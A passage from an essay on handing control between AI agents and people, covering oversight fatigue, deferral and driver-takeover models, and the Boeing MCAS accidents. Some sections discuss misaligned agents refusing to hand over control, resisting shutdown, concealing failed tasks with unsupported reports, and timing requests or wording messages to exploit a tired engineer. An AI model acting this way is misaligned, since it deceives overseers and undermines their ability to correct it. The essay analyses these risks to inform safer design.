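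This supports the claim that people take shortcuts when they oversee agents. It is much weaker evidence that oversight erodes their judgement over time. Writing an essay with AI isn't oversight, and a programmer who trusts the tests today may have done so for years. Researchers could test for this by measuring people's judgement before and after several months of supervising agents, and comparing them with similar people who had done the work themselves.

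Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. These points make search engines a poor comparison but don't establish that people can't adapt. Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often fits adaptation at least as well as it fits fatigue.

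They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseers less careful. The loop is a hypothesis, but it would affect hand-offs directly, because the same system might write the message that the engineer gets at three in the morning.

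Mitchell and colleagues' proposed remedies include rotating people between work with and without AI, regular practice at the underlying task, and enforced breaks. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling overseers in advance that some errors are tests might avoid this, since they would know that the agent had not really failed.

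### The cases that are left

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge called the remaining tasks an arbitrary collection, often with little support for the person doing them. When an operator has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

A capable controller can also hide a problem while it is still small. Automatic control counteracts changes, so the readings may look normal until the controller can no longer compensate. For example, the server agent might keep clearing space on a disk that fills a little faster every hour, and call the engineer only when it has nothing left to delete. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual changes, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

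Some of the apparent difficulty comes from which cases reach the person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 1,000 server incidents a year. Its engineers solve 99% of the 900 easy ones and 70% of the 100 hard ones. The old agent hands every incident to the engineers, while a new one handles all the easy ones itself.

| | Hand-offs a year | Solved by the engineers | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
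| Old agent | 1,000 | 96.1% | 39 |
| New agent, engineers as skilled as before | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| New agent, engineers out of practice | 100 | 60% | 40 |

The engineers' success rate falls sharply in the second row, although their skill hasn't changed and the company has fewer failures. A manager who saw only that rate might wrongly blame the engineers or the new agent. In the third row, the engineers have become somewhat worse at the hard cases, and this cancels the whole benefit of the better agent.

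What is hard for the machine is often not hard for the person, contrary to another assumption in the premise. The models that Trinh and colleagues tested often failed because they lacked a fact that the right person could supply in one sentence. An agent that needs the finance manager's permission has no technical problem. If better agents mostly stop because they lack a fact or a permission, hand-offs could become easier on average. A company can check whether this is happening by recording the reason for each hand-off.

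### More unsupervised work behind each hand-off

An agent that can work alone for longer leaves more for someone else to understand when it stops. Suppose it takes 100 actions an hour, and an engineer needs 30 seconds to review each one. She could review a 20-minute job in about 17 minutes, but an eight-hour job would take her almost seven hours.

Reading an agent's work might not be enough to understand it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the work is spread over reasoning, tools, plans and exchanges between components, some of which change or disappear. This can make it impossible in practice to answer a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan.

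An engineer taking over from an agent doesn't need the whole history if she has an accurate account of the current state. For example, she can take over a migration without knowing how the agent moved each server. But the account may contain an early mistake that later work depends on, and this becomes more likely the longer the agent works. If the agent has a 2% chance of making such a mistake in each hour, the chance of at least one in eight hours is about 15%.

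If the new agent makes these mistakes an eighth as often, an eight-hour job carries the same 2% risk as a one-hour job did before. Longer jobs therefore make the state less trustworthy only if job length grows faster than reliability improves. Companies partly control this, because they decide how long to let an agent run. A company that extends jobs until mistakes become noticeable again cancels the gain in reliability. Even if the risk per job stays the same, a mistake discovered after eight hours will usually take longer to undo.

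The engineer can limit this by having the agent stop at intermediate points to record the state and test its main assumptions. She would then have to check only the work done since the last point where the tests passed. These stops add time to every job, including the ones that would have gone well without them.

### Machines that act faster than people

In a 1960 warning that Critch and Krueger quote, Norbert Wiener considered the difference in speed one of the chief dangers of learning machines. He thought similar problems arise whenever two operators work on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

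Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, a human supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the supervisor must check the details, the computer has to work at a speed and by methods that a person can follow, even when these are less efficient.

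Suppose the old agent moves 40 servers in two hours, and errors take ten minutes to show up after a bad move. The agent has moved three or four servers by the time anyone can notice the bad move. A new agent that moves all 40 in two minutes will have finished before the first error appears. It could instead move four servers at a time, wait ten minutes after each batch, and continue only if nothing has gone wrong. The job then takes over 100 minutes, so the company loses most of the extra speed. If the agent starts with one server and doubles the batch each time, it needs only about an hour and still risks few servers at the start.

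A faster AI doesn't necessarily leave people less time to take over. The time a driver has depends on how quickly the car is approaching the roadworks, not on how fast its computer runs. A faster agent may give the engineer more time if it detects the errors sooner and pauses at once. Speed makes hand-offs harder mainly when the agent's own actions are causing the damage, or when other fast machines are reacting to those actions.

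### How greater capability could help

Fewer hand-offs can mean fewer failures even if each hand-off is harder, as in the example of the company with 1,000 incidents. A more capable system could also make each hand-off easier in several ways.

A more capable AI could hold a safe state for longer. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A server agent that can keep the shop running safely for half an hour gives the engineer time to do the same. A car that can drive itself to a parking area almost entirely removes the deadline for the driver to take over.

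A more capable AI could also warn people earlier, which generally helped the drivers in Liang and colleagues' review. But greater ability does not guarantee earlier warnings. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's size did not predict when it would pass a decision to a person, so developers probably have to train for earlier warnings separately.

Explanations seem to improve with newer models, as the summaries did in Bishop and colleagues' study. But a better explanation helps only a person who examines it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that found that people rarely engaged closely with explanations and that explanations could increase misplaced trust.

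The AI could return control in stages. The engineer might first decide only whether to pause the migration, then take charge of the servers that still use the old format, and take over the rest once she understands the problem. The closest evidence comes from experiments on dividing a task between person and machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different ways of dividing a control task, on the theory that intermediate divisions keep people involved and so improve their awareness. Endsley and Kiris's result fits that theory. These experiments support leaving people some control throughout a task, but they did not test whether returning control gradually helps somebody who had none.

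Keeping people involved can also make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid lowered overall performance because the operator kept making the decisions and also had to check the computer.

A system could choose better moments to call on a person. Conklin and colleagues propose this for submarine crews, who have to monitor cybersecurity alerts alongside their other duties. Their system would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already collects, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby. It would handle more low-value alerts itself when the crew is busy and give the operator more to review in quiet periods, which should help to preserve the operator's skill. If hand-offs worked this way, how often people practise would no longer depend on how often the system fails.

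Conklin and colleagues have not tested the proposal, and they describe its central claim as a hypothesis. They also recognise that if the system handles more alerts by itself, people could learn to approve the rest automatically. They would therefore record every alert the system handled alone and periodically require a person to review some of them.

### When no person could take over

Some situations would be too difficult for any unaided person, however much notice they had. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid and leaves one person to decide whether to shut it down. A bad decision could cause many people to suffer or die. Handing control to a person can therefore make matters worse, even though it seems cautious.

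One answer is to give the receiver an AI assistant. In Pedersen and colleagues' trial, AI helped the inexperienced doctors but not the experienced ones. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%, although a trial at her own hospital found no significant difference. AI can clearly help some people with some familiar tasks, but a receiver would be using it in an unfamiliar emergency.

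The assistant may also be better at the task than the person it assists. Wilson and colleagues summarise a review of more than 100 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, while the combination brought gains where the AI was not better. The assistant is probably stronger than the person in a situation that no unaided person can handle, so overruling it may make the decision worse. These results do not mean that people would have done better without help. A company might also keep a person in charge for reasons other than accuracy, such as legal responsibility.

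Bainbridge adds that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice at solving problems, and that they act more slowly and less smoothly than people who work out the steps themselves. The assistant also needs to be independent of the system that failed. If the server agent misinterpreted the new database format, a second copy of the same model will probably make the same mistake, and the engineer may take their agreement as confirmation.

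Another AI system could take over instead of a person. Critch and Krueger explicitly allow this in their idea of a hand-off. A simpler backup that can only keep the shop open is a good receiver if it doesn't depend on whatever caused the main agent to fail. It can respond within a second and never goes out of practice. But it has limits too, and the company still has to decide who takes over when it reaches them.

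The remaining option is not to deploy the system. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds and without warning, too fast for anyone to work out what is happening, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. Deciding not to use a system gets harder once people depend on it. Critch and Krueger compare the problem to companies that are "too big to fail", which governments cannot replace with better ones when they start to malfunction. A company that has let an agent run its servers for five years may have no staff left who could do the work.

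### When the system does not cooperate

A *misaligned* system, meaning one whose aims differ from what its developers or users intended, might not hand over control when it should, or might give the person taking over a false account of the situation. Giving the engineer more notice and better training would not solve either problem.

Critch and Krueger call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it or shut it down. One approach makes the system uncertain about its own goals, so that it treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that it should stop. They note that this can fail if designers specify the uncertainty badly, and that too much uncertainty makes the system worse at its job.

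Researchers disagree about how dangerous resistance to shutdown is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that people who cite such resistance to support concerns about human extinction need to defend their assumptions further. The paper also argues that the technical remedies considerably reduce a system's performance, so it matters how likely and severe the resistance would be. A company might accept the lower performance for an agent that runs a power station but not for one that books meeting rooms.

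An agent can misreport its work without planning to resist people. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for instance by reporting unsupported results. A dishonest report can have the same effect on the engineer as an honest mistake. In both cases she needs evidence about the servers that did not come from the agent, and a fallback that does not rely on its cooperation.

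Critch and Krueger warn that hand-off methods that work on present systems could create a false sense of security if people assume they will also work on more powerful ones. A good record encourages that assumption. If a procedure has worked in 300 hand-offs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it will fail less than about 1% of the time, as long as future hand-offs resemble past ones. Replacing the agent removes that assurance, because the new one may stop for different reasons, after longer jobs and in harder cases. If it hands over only ten times a year, collecting another 300 hand-offs will take 30 years.

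## Whether hand-offs need better models of human cognition

A company that can't wait 30 years for a new safety record could try to predict how its engineers will respond. Critch and Krueger thought that hand-off procedures might depend on better predictions of this kind, but they did not set out the argument in full. It seems to go like this:

1. Every hand-off procedure assumes something about the receiver.
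2. Hand-offs fail when the assumption is wrong.
3. Simple assumptions go wrong where conditions vary.
4. Designers therefore need better models of how people think.

Probably every hand-off procedure relies on some assumption about people. Even waiting indefinitely for a reply relies on somebody eventually answering. Procedures differ in how much depends on the assumption. If the server agent can keep the shop running for a week, the company only has to assume that an engineer will look at the problem in that time, but if the agent can manage only 20 minutes, the company needs to know who is on call and how quickly she wakes up. A designer can therefore improve a hand-off by making the assumption more accurate or by making the procedure depend on it less.

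The conclusion also goes further than the premises. If an engineer makes more mistakes at night, the agent can predict this and allow for it by checking the time, without modelling how she thinks.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A wrong assumption about pilots contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. An automatic function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both accidents, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The safety of MCAS depended on pilots countering it when it malfunctioned, although it was not an AI system and never prompted anyone to take over.

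*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS moved the tail surface when it should not. In line with official guidance, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and counter it at once with the normal controls, without exceptional skill. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that triggered MCAS in the accidents. That fault also shook the pilot's control column as a stall warning and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

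The assumption was true of some pilots. The day before the first crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the power to the motor that moves the tail surface, and landed safely. Safety assessors need to know how often crews will manage this, and under what conditions.

The accidents are strong evidence that wrong assumptions can cause disasters. Friday's five-minute limit caused a similar problem on a much smaller scale. The accidents are weaker evidence that Boeing lacked a model of cognition, because simulating the whole fault with ordinary crews might have exposed the problem without any theory of how pilots think. The Board recommended better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, which fits the argument for human models. But Boeing also made the pilots' response matter less by redesigning MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and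 never push harder than a pilot could counter with the control column.

### From one number to a simulated person

Designers can choose from a wide range of models of the human. The more detailed ones generally predict more but need more data or stronger assumptions.

| Model | What it predicts | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reaction time | Whether there is enough notice | One number |
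| Distribution of takeover times | How many people will be too slow | Many timed takeovers |
| Changing accuracy | When a person's answers become less reliable | Right and wrong answers, in order |
| Learned predictor | How this person will respond to the next request | Sensor data and outcomes from many takeovers |
| Memory of past outcomes | Who does better in each situation | Many repetitions of similar situations |
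| Mechanistic model | What a person will do, and which limitation explains it | A theory of the task, a simulator and live data |
| General simulator | How people respond in new situations | Very large records of human behaviour |

A fixed reaction time and a distribution of takeover times both leave out how well the person performs, which can change during a shift. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a person whose accuracy depends on *n*, the number of cases they have already handled. Accuracy first rises as they warm up:

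accuracy = *w*₀ + (*w*_peak − *w*₀) × (*n* / *n*_peak)²

After *n*_peak cases, tiredness takes over:

accuracy = *w*_base + (*w*_peak − *w*_base) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*_mid)))

Here *w*₀, *w*_peak and *w*_base are the starting, highest and lowest accuracy, *n*_mid is the point halfway through the decline, and *k* sets how steep the decline is.

Suppose the engineer's accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% after five alarms, and declines towards 60%, with the halfway point at 40 alarms and *k* equal to 0.1. She is right about 91% of the time after 20 alarms and 64% after 60. If the agent diagnoses 95% of easy alarms and 70% of hard ones correctly, she is better than the agent at hard alarms for roughly the first 49 alarms she handles. If half of the alarms it sends her are easy, she sees only about 25 hard ones while she is still better at them. The agent has to plan the whole session, because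 every alarm it sends makes her less accurate later.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, learns such a plan by trial and error, within limits on how much work it sends to the person. They tested it on sorting photographs into 100 categories and compared it with four methods that assume a person's accuracy never changes. Each score below is the team's accuracy averaged over every possible division of work, from the person handling all the cases to the AI handling all of them.

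| How the simulated person's accuracy changes | FALCON | Best of the other methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6 | 78.8 | 0.8 |
| Rises, then gradually falls | 76.9 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Falls quickly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 5.0 |

This result matches the argument's prediction that a better model of the person helps little when the person hardly changes and much more when they change a lot. But the simulated people followed the same kind of curve that Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on, which gave FALCON an advantage it might not have with real people.

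They also tried a curve taken from real people. In a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, recall (the share of true cases that a reader finds) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best when the simulated person followed this decline. However, the simulated person was classifying images of colon tissue, not mammograms, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies on simulated performance.

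The model would also underestimate the sleeping engineer's tiredness. It resets tiredness between sessions, to represent a night's rest, and then counts only the cases a person has handled since. An engineer who wakes at three in the morning has handled none, so the model's estimate is that she is rested.

### Tracking a person without a fixed curve

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, don't assume that expert performance follows any particular curve over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. People may also recover after a break, so a curve that only falls could be wrong by the afternoon.

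Their program updates an internal record each time it passes a case to a person and later receives feedback on whether the person was right. This record influences the next deferral. They tested the program by replaying the 200 answers that each of three people had given when labelling photographs for an existing dataset. The program raised the team's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points compared with a method that ignored time. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance.

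Much of the benefit came from accounting for time within the session. In simulations based on the same three people, a simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each position in the session did about as well. When the main program received no feedback, its accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the simulated person departed from their usual pattern, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points for the person it helped most. The results support allowing for changes in people's accuracy, but they don't show that a designer has to understand the causes.

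Mou and colleagues point out that a system learns about the person only from the cases it passes on. If it rarely does so, it can't detect that the person has recovered. This is a serious problem for the server agent, which might hand over control ten times a year and not learn until morning whether the engineer's diagnosis was right.

### Learning from sensors and from outcomes

A system can look for signs of how a person will respond next, instead of following their past answers. Before a car asks its driver to take over, *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) predicts whether the driver will respond, how long the response will take, and how good the manoeuvre will be. Its neural network uses the ten seconds before the request. The inputs include the driver's gaze, pupil size, heartbeat and sweating, what the driver is doing, a questionnaire about stress, and the car's speed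 and position.

The network predicted with 96% accuracy whether a driver would respond. It sorted takeover times into three groups (under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, and longer) with 93% accuracy. It predicted takeover quality with 83% accuracy. A good takeover meant moving about one lane sideways to avoid an obstacle, and a poorer one meant staying in the lane or swerving too far. If the network predicts a slow or poor takeover, the car could prompt the driver to pay less attention to their phone.

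These figures are less reassuring than they look. Pakdamanian and colleagues count about two million observations, but these come from 765 takeover events involving 17 people, aged 18 to 30, at a desktop simulator. Drivers who don't respond are rare but matter most, and a program can have high overall accuracy while failing to identify them. If 2% of drivers never responded, a program that always predicted a response would be 98% accurate but miss all of them. The slowest group also puts a driver who needs seven seconds together with one who needs 20.

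A system can also learn who should have control by remembering what happened before. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, use *instance-based learning*, a simplified account of how people decide from memory. A manager program stores each situation, who it put in charge and how things turned out. It then values each choice as

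*V* = Σ *pᵢ xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the outcome of a past case and *pᵢ* is the probability of recalling it, which is higher for recent and frequent cases. Suppose the server agent remembers giving the engineer write errors three times, with outcomes of +10 last week, −10 last month and +10 last year. If the recall probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, giving her the next one is worth 6 − 3 + 1 = 4.

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager on small mazes where each of two players tended to make mistakes in particular squares. The manager learned to favor whichever player was reliable in each square, and it performed up to 38% better than choosing players at random. It learned only from the results of whole games, so it didn't need information about why a player failed.

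Both players were programs, however, with one standing in for a human. The manager also needed 20,000 practice games per maze, and control passed between players at every step with no delay or briefing. The experiment supports the idea of learning each party's weaknesses from outcomes, but it leaves out most of what makes a hand-off difficult.

### A driver model in full

A mechanistic model, such as the ACT-R driver that Hajnorouzi and colleagues used, represents the limitations that produce a person's behaviour. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, also adjust their model to each driver during the takeover. They want to predict dangerous driving in the first seconds after the driver takes control, and they give their simulated driver three limitations.

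**Perceptual noise.** The simulated driver sees another car at distance *r* + *ε*, where *r* is the true distance and *ε* is a random error. The error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation

*σ*(*r*) = the smaller of √(*σ*₀² + (*kr*)²) and *σ*_max

*σ*₀ is the typical error close up and *σ*_max is the largest typical error. Sun and colleagues choose *k* so that the typical error reaches *σ*_max at 150 metres. If *σ*₀ is 1 metre and *σ*_max is 5 metres, the typical error is 1.9 metres at 50 metres. The simulated driver combines successive glimpses and gives more weight to the reliable ones.

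**Aversion to looming objects.** People react strongly to things that grow quickly in their field of view. While the car is closing on the one ahead, the simulated driver receives a penalty of

*c* × tanh(1/*τ*)

where *τ* is the estimated number of seconds until the cars meet and *c* is the driver's sensitivity. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With *c* at its highest value of 10, the penalty is about 2 when the cars are five seconds apart and 7.6 when they are one second apart. It applies ten times a second, while a crash costs 8 once, so a very sensitive driver has a strong reason to brake early.

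**Action delay.** The car carries out at time *t* the action that the driver chose *d* steps earlier:

action carried out at *t* = action chosen at *t* − *d* × 0.1 seconds

The delay can be up to two seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, the car travels 56 metres in that time.

These limitations are part of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the kind of planning model that the Electric Elves used, except that the decision-maker can't see the situation exactly. The simulated driver is rewarded for making progress, keeping to the lane, driving at about the right speed and reaching the destination, and penalised for crashing or leaving the road. A neural network trained on 50 million steps of simulated motorway driving without the limitations, then another 50 million with them. In the second stage, the strengths of the limitations varied and the network received their current values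 as inputs, so one network can imitate many different drivers.

### Fitting the model to the person at the wheel

The car can't measure a driver's perceptual noise directly, so it has to infer the four numbers *σ*₀, *σ*_max, *c* and *d* from how the person drives. Sun and colleagues do this with a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses and gives more weight to those that explain the evidence. They use 20 guesses and repeat four steps:

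1. Change each guess slightly at random, because the driver's state may have changed.
2. Simulate the last half-second of driving with each guess.
3. Increase the weight of guesses whose simulated path resembles the real one, and reduce the weight of the others.
4. Take the weighted average as the current estimate of the driver.

The half-second contains five time steps. If *θ* is one guess and *y* is the car's observed motion, the weight changes according to

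log *w*_new = log *w*_old + (1/5) × Σ log *p*(*y* | *θ*)

where *p*(*y* | *θ*) is the probability of the observed motion at each step if the guess is right. The program then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. When a few guesses have nearly all the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

For example, suppose one guess has a delay of 0.2 seconds and another has 1.5 seconds. If a work zone is close and the driver has done nothing for a second, the program gives more weight to the longer delay because it explains this better. The program then simulates the adjusted driver model three seconds ahead and warns if there is a collision in the simulation.

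### What the driver model achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the model on recordings of 41 people in a real car body surrounded by screens. The car drove itself at 100 kilometres per hour until it approached a work zone, where the driver had to brake and move right into slower traffic. Before each takeover, the drivers watched the road or a video, played a phone game, or read a book. One of eight kinds of alert then gave them between 4 and 10 seconds' notice. Each person took over 32 times, for a total of 1,312 takeovers.

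About 350 takeovers ended in a collision, more than a quarter of the total. Sun and colleagues chose 200 of these at random and compared their model with two others, one in which every vehicle keeps its speed and direction, and one that uses the simulated driver without the three limitations. The table shows how many of the collisions each model predicted, and how early.

| Warning at least this long before the collision | Adaptive driver model | Driver without limitations | Constant speed and direction |
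|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 second | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 seconds | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

The gain is large and could help drivers who take over late, when the fallback may no longer be active. A car that predicted a collision a second or two ahead could help by braking or steering.

But all 200 recordings ended in a collision, so the test can't measure how often the model gives a false warning. A program that always warned would have scored 100%. If one takeover in 1,000 ended in a collision in ordinary use, and the model wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones, it would give more than 50 false warnings for every correct one. Drivers would soon ignore the warnings or switch them off.

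The comparison also can't separate the value of modelling cognition from the value of adapting to the driver, because the adaptive model did both and the other two did neither. A program that adjusted to the last half-second of driving without accounting for perception or delay might have done nearly as well, but Sun and colleagues did not test one. They evaluated only some of the collisions because the calculations were so demanding, which also raises doubts about whether the model could run in a moving car.

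Sun and colleagues looked for independent evidence that the four numbers describe something real. On average, more than three-quarters of the periods when the estimated perceptual noise was unusually high overlapped with unusual eye movements. For sensitivity to looming, the average was about two-thirds. However, any overlap counted as a match, and the definition of unusual eye movements was broad. For one measure alone, the highest quarter and lowest tenth of values counted as unusual. Some overlap would happen by chance, and they don't estimate how much. About half of the unusual eye movements had no counterpart in the estimated noise.

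If the numbers are right, a mechanistic model would still have one advantage over a learned predictor, which is that it could be used to choose what help to give. Sun and colleagues propose simpler displays and larger safety margins for a driver who is perceiving distances badly. If the driver is reacting slowly, they propose that the car prepare the brakes or briefly keep control. They have not yet tested whether these measures help.

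### Simulating people with language models

Every model so far covers one kind of task, but a language model could in principle imitate people in any situation described in words. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) presented Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models did.

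Critics replied that predicting people's choices is different from reproducing how they think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically recall about seven, and that it gave reaction times of one millisecond. Almost any hand-off would look safe if it were tested on a simulated engineer with those abilities.

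The simulated human in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark had a similar weakness, since it answered immediately and was never wrong. Telling a language model to act tired might make it slower and less accurate, but nobody would know whether its mistakes resembled a tired engineer's. If the server agent runs on a related model, the simulated engineer may also find the agent's messages clearer than a person would.

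These simulators could still help find faults. A company could give one a thousand versions of a hand-off message and record what it does next. If it often tried to restore the backup, the company would have good reason to rewrite the message, though it would learn much less if the simulator never did.

### Managing without a model

The rival view is that designers should focus on generous notice, strong fallbacks and fewer hand-offs, and leave the human model crude. We can roughly compare the two approaches using the example of an agent deciding how long to wait for the engineer. Her decision was worth 10 and the agent's was worth 4. Her average response time was either 5 or 20 minutes, and we will suppose that both are equally likely.

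If the agent always waits up to five minutes, the hand-off is worth about 5.7 on average. If it knew each time whether she would be quick or slow, it could wait up to 12 minutes when she would be quick and 3 when she would be slow, and the average would rise to about 6.1. If the company instead raised the value of the agent's own decision from 4 to 5, the hand-off with the fixed five-minute limit would be worth about 6.3. In this example, a modest improvement in the fallback is worth more than perfect knowledge of how quickly she tends to respond. The comparison leaves out what each improvement would cost, and the agent might need only a clock to know which case it is in.

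Predicting which drivers need 12 seconds to take over is also of little use if the car can always give 15 seconds' notice. It becomes useful when the car has only eight seconds and must decide whether to hand over to the driver or brake by itself.

These measures all still require assumptions. A designer who chooses a generous buffer has to know roughly how slow people can be. A fallback works only if the machine can cope in a situation where it has just reached its limits. Fewer hand-offs can leave people out of practice, so designers may need to estimate more carefully what the receiver can do in those that remain. The rival view is most convincing where designers need only a rough upper limit on how long people take to respond and the system can safely wait that long.

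In slow tasks, the agent can also ask the engineer for a read-back instead of predicting whether they understand the backup. There is no time for a read-back when a car hands over control, so detailed models of the human are more valuable for fast hand-offs than for slow ones, at least when the person receiving a slow hand-off is awake and willing to answer.

### The missing comparison

An experiment could decide between the two views by giving some people a hand-off with a detailed human model and others a hand-off with a simple model but a longer time budget or a better fallback. Both groups would need the same number of interruptions, and the researchers would have to count false warnings as well as accidents. The driving and deferral studies above instead compare one way of predicting people with another, or with a method that treats people as unchanging. Their results can show that one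 human model is better than another, but not whether the money would be better spent on the fallback.

The gap is widest for knowledge work that lasts for hours. Sun and colleagues collected 1,312 takeovers in sessions of about two hours per person. A company whose server agent rarely hands over control is unlikely to collect that many. An engineer's poor decision is also harder to record than a collision, because it may cause no trouble until the following week. By then she may have had coffee, read the logs and called a colleague, all of which would change her performance.

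The models represent delay, noise or a falling rate of correct answers, but not what a person believes, so they also leave out the failure that matters most in her case. An engineer could be alert, quick and usually right, and still wrongly believe that restoring the midnight backup is harmless. Predicting that mistake would take a model of what she knows about this database and what she infers from the agent's message. Mou and colleagues call for records of real working sessions over long periods. Those would be a start, but they would also have to include what people thought was happening.

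### What the models cost the people they describe

More detailed models of people need more intimate data about them. DeepTake uses drivers' heartbeats, sweating and answers about stress. A similar system for engineers might record their sleep, typing and past mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of whether workers were right to monitor them individually, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions. Monitoring could also make hand-offs worse, because an engineer who knows that every wrong diagnosis counts against her has a reason to let a difficult page go to her deputy.

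Models are also likely to be less accurate for people unlike those in the data. The drivers in Sun and colleagues' study were 20 to 35 years old, with an average age of 23. A model fitted to them might misjudge an older driver, or someone who brakes with a hand control. Sun and colleagues plan to check for differences between groups.

The harm from a wrong prediction depends on whether the designer lets the system use it to shorten a person's notice. Suppose a car normally gives everyone 12 seconds but cuts this to 6 for drivers it predicts will be quick. A driver who needs 10 seconds would have been safe with the usual notice, but is put in danger if the model wrongly predicts a quick response. If the car can only lengthen the notice, that driver still gets 12 seconds despite the error. This restriction gives up some of the efficiency a model could offer, but it protects the people whose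 responses the model predicts least accurately.

A wrong prediction can also reduce human control. If a system wrongly predicts that an expert is tired, it keeps more cases, including some that it gets wrong. Mou and colleagues therefore argue that experts should be able to override the system.

Critch and Krueger were concerned about manipulation. An agent that can predict how the engineer will react to each wording of a message can choose the wording she will understand best, or the one most likely to make her say yes. If its developers reward quick acceptances, training may push it towards the second, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Basing the reward on the state of the servers the next morning would reduce the incentive, although an agent could still learn to persuade her of things that aren't true.

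The danger is greater with a misaligned agent, because it could use the same knowledge to act when people are least able to stop it. A cooperative agent could use a curve like FALCON's to avoid sending hard cases to a tired engineer, but a misaligned one could use it to wait until she has handled 60 alarms, when she will be wrong more than a third of the time, and then ask her to approve the action that best serves its own goals. A model that assumed a fixed reaction time would help it much less.

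## Whether one procedure can serve different tasks, teams and systems

Someone designing a server agent needs to know how quickly engineers wake up, and a model of how quickly drivers brake doesn't help with that. Yet Critch and Krueger hoped for procedures that carry over between settings. For that to work, some part of a procedure would have to stay the same when the delays, skills and dangers all change. The most likely candidate is the list of things every designer has to specify.

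### One specification for three cases

The table applies one list to the car, the server agent, and an automated air traffic control system that has to return a region's airspace to human controllers. The air traffic column is a sketch of an imagined system.

| What to specify | Car | Server agent | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | One driver | One engineer, then her deputy | Several controllers and a supervisor |
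| Trigger | Roadworks the car can't handle | Rising write errors | Too much traffic, or a failing radar |
| Takeover time | Seconds, but much longer for a few drivers | Minutes to an hour | Until the last controller is ready and all agree who does what |
| Time budget | Until the car reaches the roadworks | Until the disks fill | As long as the system can keep aircraft apart |
| Recoverable state | Low speed and enough clear road | Migration paused, orders still coming in | Aircraft well spaced, and few enough for people to handle |
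| Information | The hazard, in a few words | What has changed, what has failed, what needs approval | Positions, instructions already given, who is responsible for each aircraft |
| Acceptance | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Read-back, then an explicit step to take control | Each controller confirms, and every aircraft has exactly one controller |
| Fallback | Slow down and stop somewhere safe | Freeze, roll back or close the shop | Stop departures and hold arrivals outside the region |
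| Others who may need the same receivers | None | The company's other agents | Neighbouring regions |

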